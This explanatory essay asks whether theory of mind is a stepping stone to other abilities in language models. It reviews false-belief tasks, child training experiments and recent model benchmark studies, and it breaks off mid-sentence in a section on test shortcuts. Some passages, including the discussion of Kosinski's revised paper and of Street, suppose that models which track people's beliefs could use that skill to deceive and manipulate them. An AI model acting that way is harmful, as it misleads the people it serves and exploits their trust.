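# Whether theory of mind is a stepping stone to more complex mental abilities in AI systems

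## What theory of mind is and what it would mean for it to be a stepping stone

Theory of mind is the ability to infer mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone sees a woman rummaging in her purse and infers that she wants her phone and believes it's in there. Psychologists have tested this ability in children for more than forty years. More recently, AI researchers have given similar tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of them hold that an AI system with theory of mind will gain further abilities from it, including planning around other people, persuading, deceiving, cooperating, judging right and wrong, and perhaps knowing itself. Whether they are right determines how much we should infer from a high score on a theory-of-mind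 test. It also bears on whether training a system to understand people would make it better at manipulating them.

The term comes from a paper about chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe a belief or a wish directly, and because the system of inferences can be used to predict what others will do. They deliberately left aside whether the theory has to be accurate or complete.

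Premack and Woodruff showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah short videotapes of a person in a cage struggling to reach some bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors fell on one problem, in which the person had to lift heavy blocks off a box. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah understood what the person wanted and assumed that the person knew how to get it. They conceded that this experiment alone could not settle the matter, because Sarah might have been completing a sequence familiar from her own life, or choosing what she would do in the cage. They called this last possibility empathy and regarded it as a partial theory of mind, one that covers another's purposes but not their knowledge.

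### The false-belief task

Most beliefs are true, and true beliefs are poor tests of theory of mind. If Sally correctly believes that her marble is in the basket, anyone who knows where the marble is can predict where she will look without considering what she believes. Bloom and German (2000) describe the solution, which is to ask for a prediction that depends on a false belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a task for children in 1983, and *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) simplified it into what became the standard version.

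In the story, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back?

Sally will look in the basket. Predicting this, as Leslie (2000) points out, requires considering both her desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. A child who keeps track only of the marble answers "the box", as younger children consistently do.

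Researchers grade such questions by order, the number of minds nested inside one another. In the Open University's *Alternative ToM tasks*, "he thinks that…" is first-order and "he thinks that she thinks…" is second-order. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is therefore a first-order question, and "Where does Ann think that Sally thinks the marble is?" is a second-order one. In the original story both have the same answer, the basket, so a correct answer to the second-order question proves little. The answers differ if Sally peeps back through the door and sees the switch without Ann noticing her. Sally then thinks the marble is in the box, while Ann still thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket.

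Some authors, such as Street (2024) in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, also count the thinker's own mind, so that "I think you believe that she knows" has three orders rather than the two counted here. Street puts the limit for most people at five orders, or four by the count used here. Premack and Woodruff had also guessed that people grow uncomfortable at about four steps.

Right and wrong answers are both hard to interpret. Bloom and German stress that the task is hard even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, since the child must also follow what two characters do. In 1990 Debbie Zaitchik introduced a way to check for this, the "false photograph" story, which The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* recounts. Sally puts a ball in one container and takes a Polaroid of it there, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in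 the picture. The photograph is out of date, like a false belief, but the child doesn't have to reason about anyone's thoughts. Failing both stories suggests that the child has difficulty with something other than understanding minds.

A right answer may come from a shortcut, such as the rule "the character is always wrong", that needs no reasoning about minds. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) illustrate this difficulty with the example of a person who opens a door for a colleague. The person may have worked out what the colleague wants, or may simply always open doors. An onlooker cannot tell which, even though the two processes are quite different.

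### Language models and the best-known form of the claim

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numbers are adjusted during training so that it predicts the next word in a text. Developers usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as a correct solution or a won game. A reasoning model is a language model trained, often by reinforcement learning, to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

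Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford, explained why theory of mind might emerge in a system trained to predict words in an interview with Dolan (2025), *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*. He argued that what people write reflects their reasoning, personality and emotions, so a system that predicts their next word well has to model those too. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how deep the modelling has to go, because a system could predict much of what people write from patterns in language alone.

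The best-known claim that theory of mind (ToM) leads to other abilities also comes from Kosinski. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Kosinski gave false-belief stories to a series of models and found that the newest solved most of them. The models might have exploited some unknown pattern in language, Kosinski wrote, or an ability like ToM might be emerging as a byproduct of better language skills. Such an ability would enable AI to develop "other abilities that rely on ToM", of which Kosinski named empathy, moral judgement and self-consciousness. Discover Magazine's *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* (2023) reprinted this statement the same month.

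The sentence is a conjecture. Kosinski tested only false beliefs and did not measure any model's empathy, moral judgement or self-consciousness. To support the claim that these "rely on" theory of mind, Kosinski's introduction cites works about humans and other animals. Critics at the time mostly questioned whether the models had theory of mind at all. *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson, 2023) reports that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University suspected the models of having memorised answers from published articles about such tests, and that the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik wanted more careful testing before anyone credited them with theory of mind.

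Kosinski's position seems to have changed. The revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), no longer has the sentence about developing other abilities. Its replacement is a more modest expectation that machines able to track people's states of mind will be better at dealing with them, whether by giving advice and calming conflicts or by deceit and manipulation. In the interview with Dolan, Kosinski called theory of mind "one of many emergent abilities" in modern systems and listed it alongside reasoning, planning, strategising and influencing others, all of them improving quickly. This differs from the view in the preprint, because abilities can improve together without any of them helping the others develop.

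Street, a researcher at Google, gives the fullest list of what theory of mind might enable in a language model. With individual users, it could help a model infer what a user wants when the request is unclear. A person who types "help me file my tax return" may want an adviser, a completed form or a lesson in how tax works. It could also help a model adapt its tone and the difficulty of its explanations, and respond with empathy. In groups, it could help a model weigh the effects of an action on different people, settle conflicts between them and make moral judgements closer to people's own. Street expects theory of mind to help models compete as readily as it helps them cooperate. Children grow more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, but ringleaders of school bullying have better theory of mind than their followers or victims.

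Most of Street's evidence also comes from people. The main exception is a set of simulations in which simple artificial agents that reasoned at higher orders won more in a negotiation game. Street acknowledges this gap, and the paper's first recommendation is to find out whether theory of mind already shapes what language models produce.

### Four relations that "stepping stone" can mean

Kosinski's "rely on" and Street's "might enable" could each describe several relations between theory of mind and a further ability. Evidence for one of these relations may have no bearing on another.

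Theory of mind may be a *component* of the further ability. A salesperson who tailors a pitch to what the customer already believes is using theory of mind to persuade, and would persuade less well without it. A much stronger claim is that theory of mind is a *prerequisite*, meaning that the further ability cannot appear without it. Stock phrases and flattery also persuade, so theory of mind can be a component of skilled persuasion without being a prerequisite for all persuasion. *Transfer* occurs when training a model on theory of mind improves another ability that was not trained. Transfer can also be negative, when the other ability gets worse. Lastly, the two abilities may have a *common cause*. Larger models with better general reasoning may do better on both false-belief stories and moral dilemmas, just as they do better on algebra.

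Researchers can tell these apart by training a model in theory of mind and measuring the other ability, comparing the two abilities across many models, or disabling theory of mind in a model and seeing what else fails.

| Relation | Train theory of mind, then measure the other ability | Compare many models | Remove theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | It improves, if weak theory of mind was holding it back | The two rise together, even among models of equal general ability | It gets worse |
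| Prerequisite | It becomes possible, but may need training of its own before it appears | No model has it without theory of mind; some may have theory of mind without it | It fails, unless the model needed theory of mind only while learning |
| Transfer | It changes, for better or worse | No firm expectation | No firm expectation |
| Common cause | It stays the same, unless the training also raised the shared cause | The two rise together, but not among models of equal general ability | It survives |

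Theory of mind is a stepping stone if acquiring it affects what a system can do next. This is true under the first three relations but not under a common cause, where a developer could add theory of mind to a model or remove it without changing the other ability.

The trouble is that a common cause produces the same correlations as a real dependence. A toy calculation shows how strong they can be. Suppose that every model has some level of general ability, G, and that its scores for theory of mind, T, and moral judgement, M, each depend on G plus some unrelated noise:

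T = 0.9 G + noise

M = 0.9 G + noise

If G, T and M all have a variance of 1, the correlation between T and M is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That is high by the standards of psychology, even though T has no effect on M. Among models with the same G the correlation drops to zero, which is why the questions in the table are about models of equal general ability. In practice nobody measures G perfectly, so some of the correlation remains after controlling for the measured value. The remainder looks just like what we would see if T were a component of M.

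In Kosinski's revised paper, scores on two types of false-belief task correlated at 0.98 across eleven models. Kosinski took this as a sign that a single factor, perhaps an ability to detect false beliefs, drives performance on both. That may be true, but almost any two skills that improved over the five years the sample covers would also correlate strongly. The models ranged from GPT-1 (2018) to GPT-4 (2023). The smaller and older ones solved no tasks of either type, and GPT-4 solved most of both.

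Training experiments are better evidence because the researcher changes one thing and measures another, but a common cause can affect them too. Training on intricate stories about who saw what may simply make a model a more careful reader, which would help it with many tasks. Researchers can check for this by training a second copy of the model for as long on equally hard material that doesn't involve minds, such as false-photograph stories. If both copies improve equally at moral judgement, the improvement came from demanding practice in general rather than from theory of mind. Shortcuts can cause the opposite error. A model that learns "the character is always wrong" will score well on false-belief stories but carry nothing over to other tasks, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that theory of mind does not transfer.

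The claim that theory of mind is a prerequisite for a more complex ability is the easiest to refute, because one system that has the ability without theory of mind is a counterexample. Van der Meulen and her colleagues list several possible counterexamples. One is a program for Coloured Trails, a negotiation game in which players trade chips. Its developers trained it on records of human play, with no explicit reasoning about the other player, and it did about as well as a program built to reason about the opponent's mind. Van der Meulen and her colleagues accept that theory of mind is useful in this game, and more so as the game gets more complicated. So theory of mind may well be a component of good negotiation there, but a program can also manage without it by learning from past games.

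Another of their examples shows why the removal test needs care. In cooperative counting tasks, partners had to think about each other to settle on a joint strategy. After that, they could follow the strategy without thinking about each other, as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same. An experimenter who removed theory of mind at that stage would see no damage and might conclude that it had never mattered, even though the partners had needed it to learn the strategy.

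It is also unclear exactly what to remove. Van der Meulen and colleagues argue from brain research that human theory of mind depends on many processes, which vary with the task, rather than on a single module. If the same holds for language models, switching off the parts of a network that are most active on false-belief stories could miss some of the ability and could also destroy the model's capacity to follow a story. A drop in moral judgement afterwards is evidence that theory of mind is a stepping stone only if the model can still follow a story well enough to say where the ball is in Sally's photograph.

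## What studies of children show about theory of mind and later abilities

Psychologists can teach children theory of mind and see what else changes. The best-known experiment of this kind was about lying. A successful lie makes someone believe something false, so a child who understands false beliefs should be better at lying.

### Teaching children theory of mind

Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, first looked for three-year-olds who did not yet lie. They used a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. The child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were shut. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked under the cup the child pointed to. Children who pointed to the wrong cup kept the candy. The researchers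 selected 42 children who pointed to the right cup on all ten trials, losing the candy each time.

These children then had six training sessions, one every other day. A randomly chosen group learned about minds, while the rest practised reasoning about quantities. In one exercise about minds, children guessed what was in a pencil box, found that it held something other than pencils, and said what another person would think was inside. Afterwards, the group that had learned about minds did better on theory-of-mind tasks and also lied more in the candy game. The difference lasted for more than a month.

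Because the children were randomly assigned and both groups had the same number of lessons, a common cause is an unlikely explanation. But the control children also lied more as the testing went on, so lessons about minds were not the only route to lying. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), children just under three played a similar hiding game every day. Most began with little or no ability to deceive and were deceiving systematically by the tenth day, without any lessons about minds. Some may have worked out what the adult would believe, while others may have used a shortcut, noticing only that pointing to the other cup wins treats. So theory of mind helps children to start lying, but these experiments don't establish that it is a prerequisite.

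Older children responded in a similar way when the lie was a kind one. In *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper. The woman who had supposedly picked it then asked how they liked it. The experiment continued with 66 children who had told her the truth. Once a week for four weeks, about half of them discussed stories about misunderstandings, jokes, persuasion and double bluffs, while the others discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks after the last lesson, they all received another bad present and could score one point for a polite lie and another for backing it up plausibly. The trained group averaged 0.81 and the control group 0.21, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Six months later the gap was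 gone (0.38 against 0.44), and so was the trained group's advantage in understanding the stories.

This result is weaker than it looks. Some of the training stories were about lying, including one in which a girl gets her friend off a swing by pretending that the friend's mother wants her home. Gao and colleagues had removed a story about a white lie to avoid coaching the children, but the lessons still covered what a character could say to change someone's mind. Each group also had its lessons together, with its own student teacher, so a difference between the teachers could explain part of the gap. The children's individual gains in theory of mind accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in their lying.

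Lessons about other people's beliefs may also help children understand their own memory. *Training Preschoolers on First-Order False Belief Understanding* (Lecce, Bianco and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 62 four- and five-year-olds had lessons about either false beliefs or physical events. The false-belief group improved on harder theory-of-mind tasks and on metamemory, or knowledge of how memory works (for instance, that a long list is harder to remember than a short one). The gains held for two months.

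Lecce and Bianco (2019), in *The role of false-belief understanding in preschoolers’ development of metamemory*, obtained much the same result with 66 children and asked which part of the training was responsible. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect on one outcome works through its effect on another. Gains in first-order, but not second-order, false-belief understanding accounted for the improvement in metamemory. This fits the idea that metamemory improves because children realise beliefs can be wrong. But only the lessons were assigned at random, not how much each child gained from them, so a bright child may have improved on both tests for other reasons.

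Such lessons appear to improve theory of mind itself, but estimates of the gain vary widely. Roheger, Hranovska and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of social cognition training success*, pooled twelve randomised trials. For children aged three to five, they estimated a gain of 2.51 standard deviations over the control groups. This would put the average trained child ahead of 99% of untrained children, which is hard to believe after a few short sessions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 4.53, the trials disagreed widely, and there were signs that small or disappointing results had gone unpublished. When Roheger and colleagues assumed that every trial was measuring the same effect, the estimate for all ages fell from 3.40 to 1.24. An earlier meta-analysis of 45 experiments with 1,529 children, cited by Gao and colleagues, found a gain of 0.75, which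 is still substantial for an educational programme.

Training in theory of mind mostly improves children's scores on tests that resemble the lessons. Roheger and colleagues found little research on whether it also improves other social abilities, and training one theory of mind skill doesn't always improve another. In one of the trials they list, 48 children spent four weeks with picture books, and half of them had versions with many words about thinking. Those children became better at explaining false beliefs but no better at predicting what someone with a false belief would do.

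The meta-analysis *Working memory training in typically developing children* found that training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, improved closely related skills by 0.46 standard deviations but distant ones, such as mathematics, by only 0.12. The effects were smaller in better-designed studies. If theory of mind training works similarly, the results of the lying experiments are less surprising, because pointing a rival to the wrong cup to win a prize is very similar to a false-belief task. The experiments are good evidence that theory of mind is a component of deception, but they give little reason to expect that training it would improve less closely related abilities.

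### Following children without training them

Most of the other evidence consists of correlations, which are usually small. *Meta-Analysis of Theory of Mind and Peer Popularity* (2015) pooled twenty studies of 2,096 children and found that those with better theory of mind tended to be more popular. The correlation was 0.19, so theory of mind accounts for less than 4% of the differences in popularity. The correlation was stronger for girls (0.30) than for boys (0.12). Two meta-analyses from 2021, also cited by Gao and colleagues, found small positive correlations between theory of mind and lying. In one of them, the correlation was about equally strong for lies that help others and lies that harm them.

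Longitudinal studies, which test the same children repeatedly, can at least show what came first. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting shortly before they turned four. Children lied more later on if they already understood that people want different things and that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it. Their ability to hold back an impulse also predicted lying, but their understanding of false beliefs did not. This seems to conflict with the usual explanation for the candy experiment. A possible explanation for both results is that hiding a candy may only require knowing that the other person doesn't know where it is, and children also learn this from the pencil-box exercise.

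Persuasion is so closely related to theory of mind that researchers struggle to measure them separately. In a typical task, the child picks the argument most likely to persuade a listener with particular beliefs and preferences. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* notes that researchers often score persuasion by how well a child considers the listener's point of view, which by itself produces some correlation with theory of mind. Even so, the findings are mixed. Slaughter, Peterson and Moore (2013) reported a link in *I can talk you into it*, but Bartsch, London and Campbell (2007) found no systematic one.

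A larger project, *Nimble negotiators* (2018), studied 167 children aged three to twelve, including deaf and autistic children, as they tried to persuade someone in unscripted conversations. Sophisticated arguments became more common with age in every group. Age is an obvious common cause of better theory of mind and better arguments, since most abilities improve between three and twelve.

The evidence on knowledge of one's own memory is more consistent. In one longitudinal study of 83 children, understanding of false beliefs at four and a half predicted metamemory six months later, even after controlling for verbal ability. This agrees with the training experiments. But knowing facts about memory is different from sensing, in the moment, whether you remember something. *Two-year-olds’ visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring* reports results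 that fit better with separate systems for understanding minds and for monitoring one's own memory. The three-year-olds in that study could not yet monitor their memory reliably, though, so it is weak evidence either way.

Studies of moral judgement usually test children with a story about an accident. For example, a child helping to tidy a classroom throws away a paper bag, not knowing that a classmate has left a cupcake in it. An adult would judge the helper leniently because of what the helper believed. *Priming Children’s Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* cites research in which children who passed a false-belief task judged people who caused accidental harm more leniently than children who failed. The paper also explains that this result is difficult to interpret because passing the task takes self-control and other general skills, which may themselves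 help a child look past the bad outcome.

*Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* describes a similar pattern in teenagers living in institutions. They judged accidental harm more severely than failed attempts to do harm, while a comparison group judged the failed attempts more severely. Poorer theory of mind was associated with harsher judgements of accidents. But growing up in an institution could affect both abilities in many ways. Theory of mind is plausibly a component of judging accidents, since the judgement depends on what the person believed. None of this evidence extends to moral questions that don't depend on someone's beliefs or intentions.

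### Abilities that come before theory of mind

In some of the clearest experiments, theory of mind is the result rather than the cause. Hale and Tager-Flusberg (2003), whose results Roheger and colleagues tabulate, divided sixty children aged about four into three groups and gave each group two training sessions. The first group practised false-belief stories. The second practised sentential complements, which are clauses that complete a verb, such as "that the marble is in the basket" in "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket". The third practised relative clauses, such as "who left the room" in "the girl who left the room".

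The children who practised complements and those who practised false beliefs both improved at false-belief tasks, but the false-belief group did not improve at complements. The group that practised relative clauses improved only at relative clauses, so the benefit did not come from language practice in general. One likely reason complement practice helped is that a complement can be false inside a true sentence. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" can be true even when the marble is in the box.

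False-belief questions contain such clauses, so the children may merely have learned to understand the question. In a later experiment, the researchers kept complements out of the test questions. Children who had practised with first-person complements (such as "I think that…") still progressed more than children who had done the same activities in simpler sentences. Roheger and colleagues, however, list two Spanish experiments, with 78 and 104 children, in which language training produced a significant gain only in telling appearance from reality, such as recognising that a candle looks like a tomato.

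Peterson and Siegal's *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism* summarises eleven studies of deaf children, which provide further evidence about language. Deaf children with hearing families tend to acquire theory of mind late, and generally do no better on false-belief tests than autistic people of similar mental age. One explanation is that these deaf children miss early conversations at home about what people think and want.

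Self-control also matters. Psychologists usually study it as part of executive function, which also includes working memory and switching between rules. Osterhaus, Sodian and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind*, followed 203 German children from the age of four, 158 of whom remained in the study at seven and a half. Executive function at four predicted theory of mind at seven and a half, but not at five and a half. When they reversed their statistical model so that theory of mind predicted executive function, it fitted the data poorly. General cognitive ability predicted both executive function and theory of mind at four and at five and a half, as we would expect if a common cause explained part of the relation between them.

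In 2018 Ding and colleagues reversed their lying experiment by training children to deceive in the hide-and-seek game, and the children's theory of mind improved. So the correlation between lying and theory of mind probably reflects influence in both directions, and a child who learns to lie by trial and error may come to understand beliefs partly as a result.

### Theory of mind may be several abilities

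So far, "theory of mind" has meant whatever a given test measured, which is fine if the tests all measure the same ability. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a range of theory of mind tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. Scores on the different tests were almost unrelated at every age. Among the adults, the correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.125, so a person's score on one test was practically useless for predicting their score on another.

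Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, objected that Warnell and Redcay had chosen tests for variety rather than to examine a theory, and hadn't controlled for adults' vocabulary or executive function. The second objection is weaker, because controlling for shared influences normally makes correlations smaller, so omitting those controls is unlikely to explain correlations near zero.

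Montgomery and colleagues then ran their own tests on 207 young adults. The correlations between the tests were statistically significant but mostly very weak. The strongest was between questions about nested false beliefs and "strange stories", in which the reader has to explain why a character says something that isn't literally true. These two tests formed a single factor with a third, in which people describe animated shapes that seem to chase or tease one another. The factor did not include judging emotions from photographs of eyes. The three tests in the factor all involve working out what characters in a story are thinking, and scores were more closely related to vocabulary than to executive function. The factor may partly reflect skill with stories.

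Unreliable tests may hide some real coherence. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Chance shrinks the correlation between two tests according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The three-question test that Osterhaus and colleagues gave children aged seven and a half had an estimated reliability of 0.47. Two tests with that reliability would correlate at only 0.47 even if they measured the same ability, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.14. Many adults also score near the maximum on theory-of-mind tests, which leaves little variation in scores to correlate with other abilities. Correcting for low reliability can't turn a correlation of zero into a large one, though.

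Results from children are somewhat more coherent. Montgomery and colleagues describe a study of 466 primary-school children in which understanding nested false beliefs, interpreting strange stories and reading emotions from eyes were grouped into one factor, while noticing broken social norms and reasoning about ambiguous situations were separate factors. In *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, Dowker and Frye (2025) still regard it as an open question whether theory of mind is a single ability. It seems safest to treat it as a family of loosely related skills, so a general claim such as "theory of mind leads to persuasion" is hard to assess until someone specifies the skill. For instance, we can infer little about whether recognising emotions helps children lie from evidence that understanding false beliefs does.

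### The order in which children pass the tests

Wellman and Liu (2004) arranged five theory-of-mind tasks into a scale. Children tend to pass them in the same order, so a child who passes a later task has usually passed the earlier ones. Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, in *The Mind Behind the Message*, added a sixth step after testing 184 children aged three to twelve.

| Step | What the child has to understand |
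|---|---|
| Diverse desires | Two people can want different things |
| Diverse beliefs | Two people can believe different things |
| Knowledge access | Someone who has never looked in a box doesn't know what is in it |
| False belief | Someone may think a sweets box holds sweets when it holds a toy pig |
| Hidden emotion | People can show a feeling they don't have |
| Sarcasm (the added step) | People can mean the opposite of what they say |

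Children could pass the tasks in the table in this order because one ability builds on another, because a single ability grows and the later tasks demand more of it, or because different abilities mature on different schedules. Front teeth, for example, come in before molars but don't produce them. Bianco and colleagues (2025) note that Wellman and Liu meant the scale to describe development rather than explain it. Autistic children pass the tasks in a different order, so at least one of the usual earlier steps isn't necessary for a step that usually comes later.

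The format of a question can also change the order. In the study by Osterhaus and colleagues, 76% of children aged seven and a half passed a third-order false-belief test, but only 65% passed a second-order one. Children probably don't learn to follow three nested minds before two. A more likely explanation is that the third-order test consisted of two true-or-false statements, and a child who guesses will get both right a quarter of the time.

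Osterhaus and colleagues tried to decide between two accounts of how children move from first-order to more advanced theory of mind. In the first, children need a new insight, that people have beliefs about beliefs. In the second, they already have the concept and need only more memory and self-control to apply it to complicated stories. Nearly half of the children in the stronger group at five and a half were in the weaker group at seven and a half, when the tests became more advanced. Theory-of-mind scores at those two ages were barely related (0.11), although scores at four did predict scores at seven and a half (0.29). Early success evidently wasn't enough to ensure later success, which favours the first account to some extent. But with only three or four questions at each age, chance alone would move many children between groups.

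In *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues (2020) measured how infants of 14 and 18 months reacted to scenes about people's intentions and false beliefs, then tested the same children's theory of mind at four or five. Their first experiment found no link between the early reactions and the later results, even though the reactions look like a first step towards the later understanding.

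### What carries over to systems that learn from text

Some of this evidence is about what the tasks require rather than about children, so it should apply to AI systems too. A child or a program that sets out to plant a false belief has to represent in some way what the other party will believe. As with children, though, a system rewarded for winning the candy game could learn to point to the other cup without representing anyone's belief.

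Language models are much less likely to follow the human timetable. Children develop theory of mind while their memory and self-control are limited and they are still learning language. A language model learns from adult writing, in which sarcasm, white lies, moral verdicts and simple statements of desire appear side by side. It has been trained on countless sentences of the form "she thinks that…" before anyone gives it a false-belief story. It need not master diverse desires before sarcasm, and it might learn to write a persuasive letter before it can keep track of who saw the marble move. A model that fails an early step on the human scale may therefore still have abilities that children acquire years later, and passing a late step doesn't guarantee that it can pass the early ones.

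The training results are also uncertain evidence about AI systems, because the children in the candy game had a reason to lie but lacked the ability. A language model has already been trained on text containing many lies, so lessons about false beliefs may add nothing new. However, researchers can run better-controlled experiments on models than on children. Two copies of a language model are identical until their training differs, whereas Hale and Tager-Flusberg could not be sure that their three groups of children started out alike.

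## How well language models do on theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind can only be a stepping stone for language models if they have some of it. By 2023, the best model did about as well as a six-year-old on false-belief stories, and the models of 2025 made almost no mistakes on the classic ones. It is unclear how much these results prove, because some popular tests have easy shortcuts and the newest models do badly on questions designed to rule these out.

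### Early results

Kosinski designed the revised experiment so that simple shortcuts would fail. Each of the 40 tasks consisted of eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and a reversed version of each. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task, so one that assumed the character was always wrong would solve none, and one that guessed between two answers would solve about one in 256. ChatGPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, which matched six-year-olds in earlier studies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the classic stories and their answers are all over the internet. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the models could not have memorised Kosinski's stories, because a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them from scratch.

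Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, showed in 2023 that small changes to such tests could make a model fail them. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam would expect chocolate. When Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate".

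Ullman assumed that people would find such changes trivial. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a range of tests and found GPT-4 at or above human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. But Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) acknowledge in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that Strachan's human participants also did worse on the altered stories, though still much better than the models. Some of the failures may therefore have had little to do with reasoning about minds. For example, a model that doesn't connect "transparent" with being able to see inside will get Sam's belief wrong however well it understands beliefs.

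In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested deeper nesting. They wrote seven short stories about situations such as infidelity and rivalry at work, with true-or-false statements about what the characters thought about one another's thoughts. They collected 29,259 answers from people in the UK. On the deepest statements (sixth-order by their count, fifth-order by the count used here), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and people 82%.

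The paper describes this as GPT-4 exceeding adults, but its own statistical test found no significant difference. There were only 14 different statements at each order, and the human score was the share of them that a majority of participants got right. One order lower, people scored 98% and GPT-4 82%, and that difference was significant. Across all orders, people scored 90% and GPT-4 89%. So GPT-4, tested in January 2024, did about as well as adults on this test, but there is little reason to think it did better.

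### What reasoning models changed

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave the classic tests to models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. The models made one mistake on the Sally-Anne stories and very few when explaining why characters lie, joke or bluff. The researchers then wrote new alterations in Ullman's style, since newer models might have seen the published ones in training.

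Claude provided the most useful comparison because the researchers could switch its reasoning off. It earned full marks on ten of the fourteen altered questions with reasoning on, but only 70% of the marks on the same ten with reasoning off. In one of the questions, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

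No model fully solved the other four questions. In one of them, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu will see the flower after coming home, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail here because they can't picture the scene. It seems at least as likely that Claude recognised a familiar type of story and gave the usual answer.

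De Haan and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already sometimes find, rather than giving them new theory-of-mind abilities. Fourteen questions are weak evidence for this, but the shoebox exchange is consistent with it. If they are right, general reasoning could be a shared cause of high scores on theory-of-mind tests and many others.

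In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on three benchmarks and found no consistent benefit from reasoning. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, worse on ToMATO, and had mixed results on Hi-ToM, a set of computer-generated stories with questions up to the fourth order. On Hi-ToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69% at its highest. Gong and colleagues infer that long deliberation harms reasoning about minds.

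A limit on output length may explain part of this. Where they could, the researchers capped each model's output at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so some of them may have been cut off. Forcing one small model, Qwen3-8B, to stop reasoning and answer after 1,500 tokens raised its score from 48% to 71%, which fits this explanation. R1 also often worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and its score rose from 55% to 69% when the researchers removed them.

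Games test whether a model can use what it infers about someone. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that took account of what the employee would expect it to do. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how deeply it reasoned to suit how sophisticated its opponent was, and it outperformed people.

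The three weaker models all earned more when the researchers told them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains to better prediction of the opponent, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, yet Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Players that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models less predictable.

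### Shortcuts in the tests

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for shortcuts systematically. They showed a language model a sample of questions and answers from each of eight datasets and asked it to suggest rules that would produce the right answers without any reasoning. They then turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if

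accuracy of the rule − accuracy of guessing ≥ 0.2

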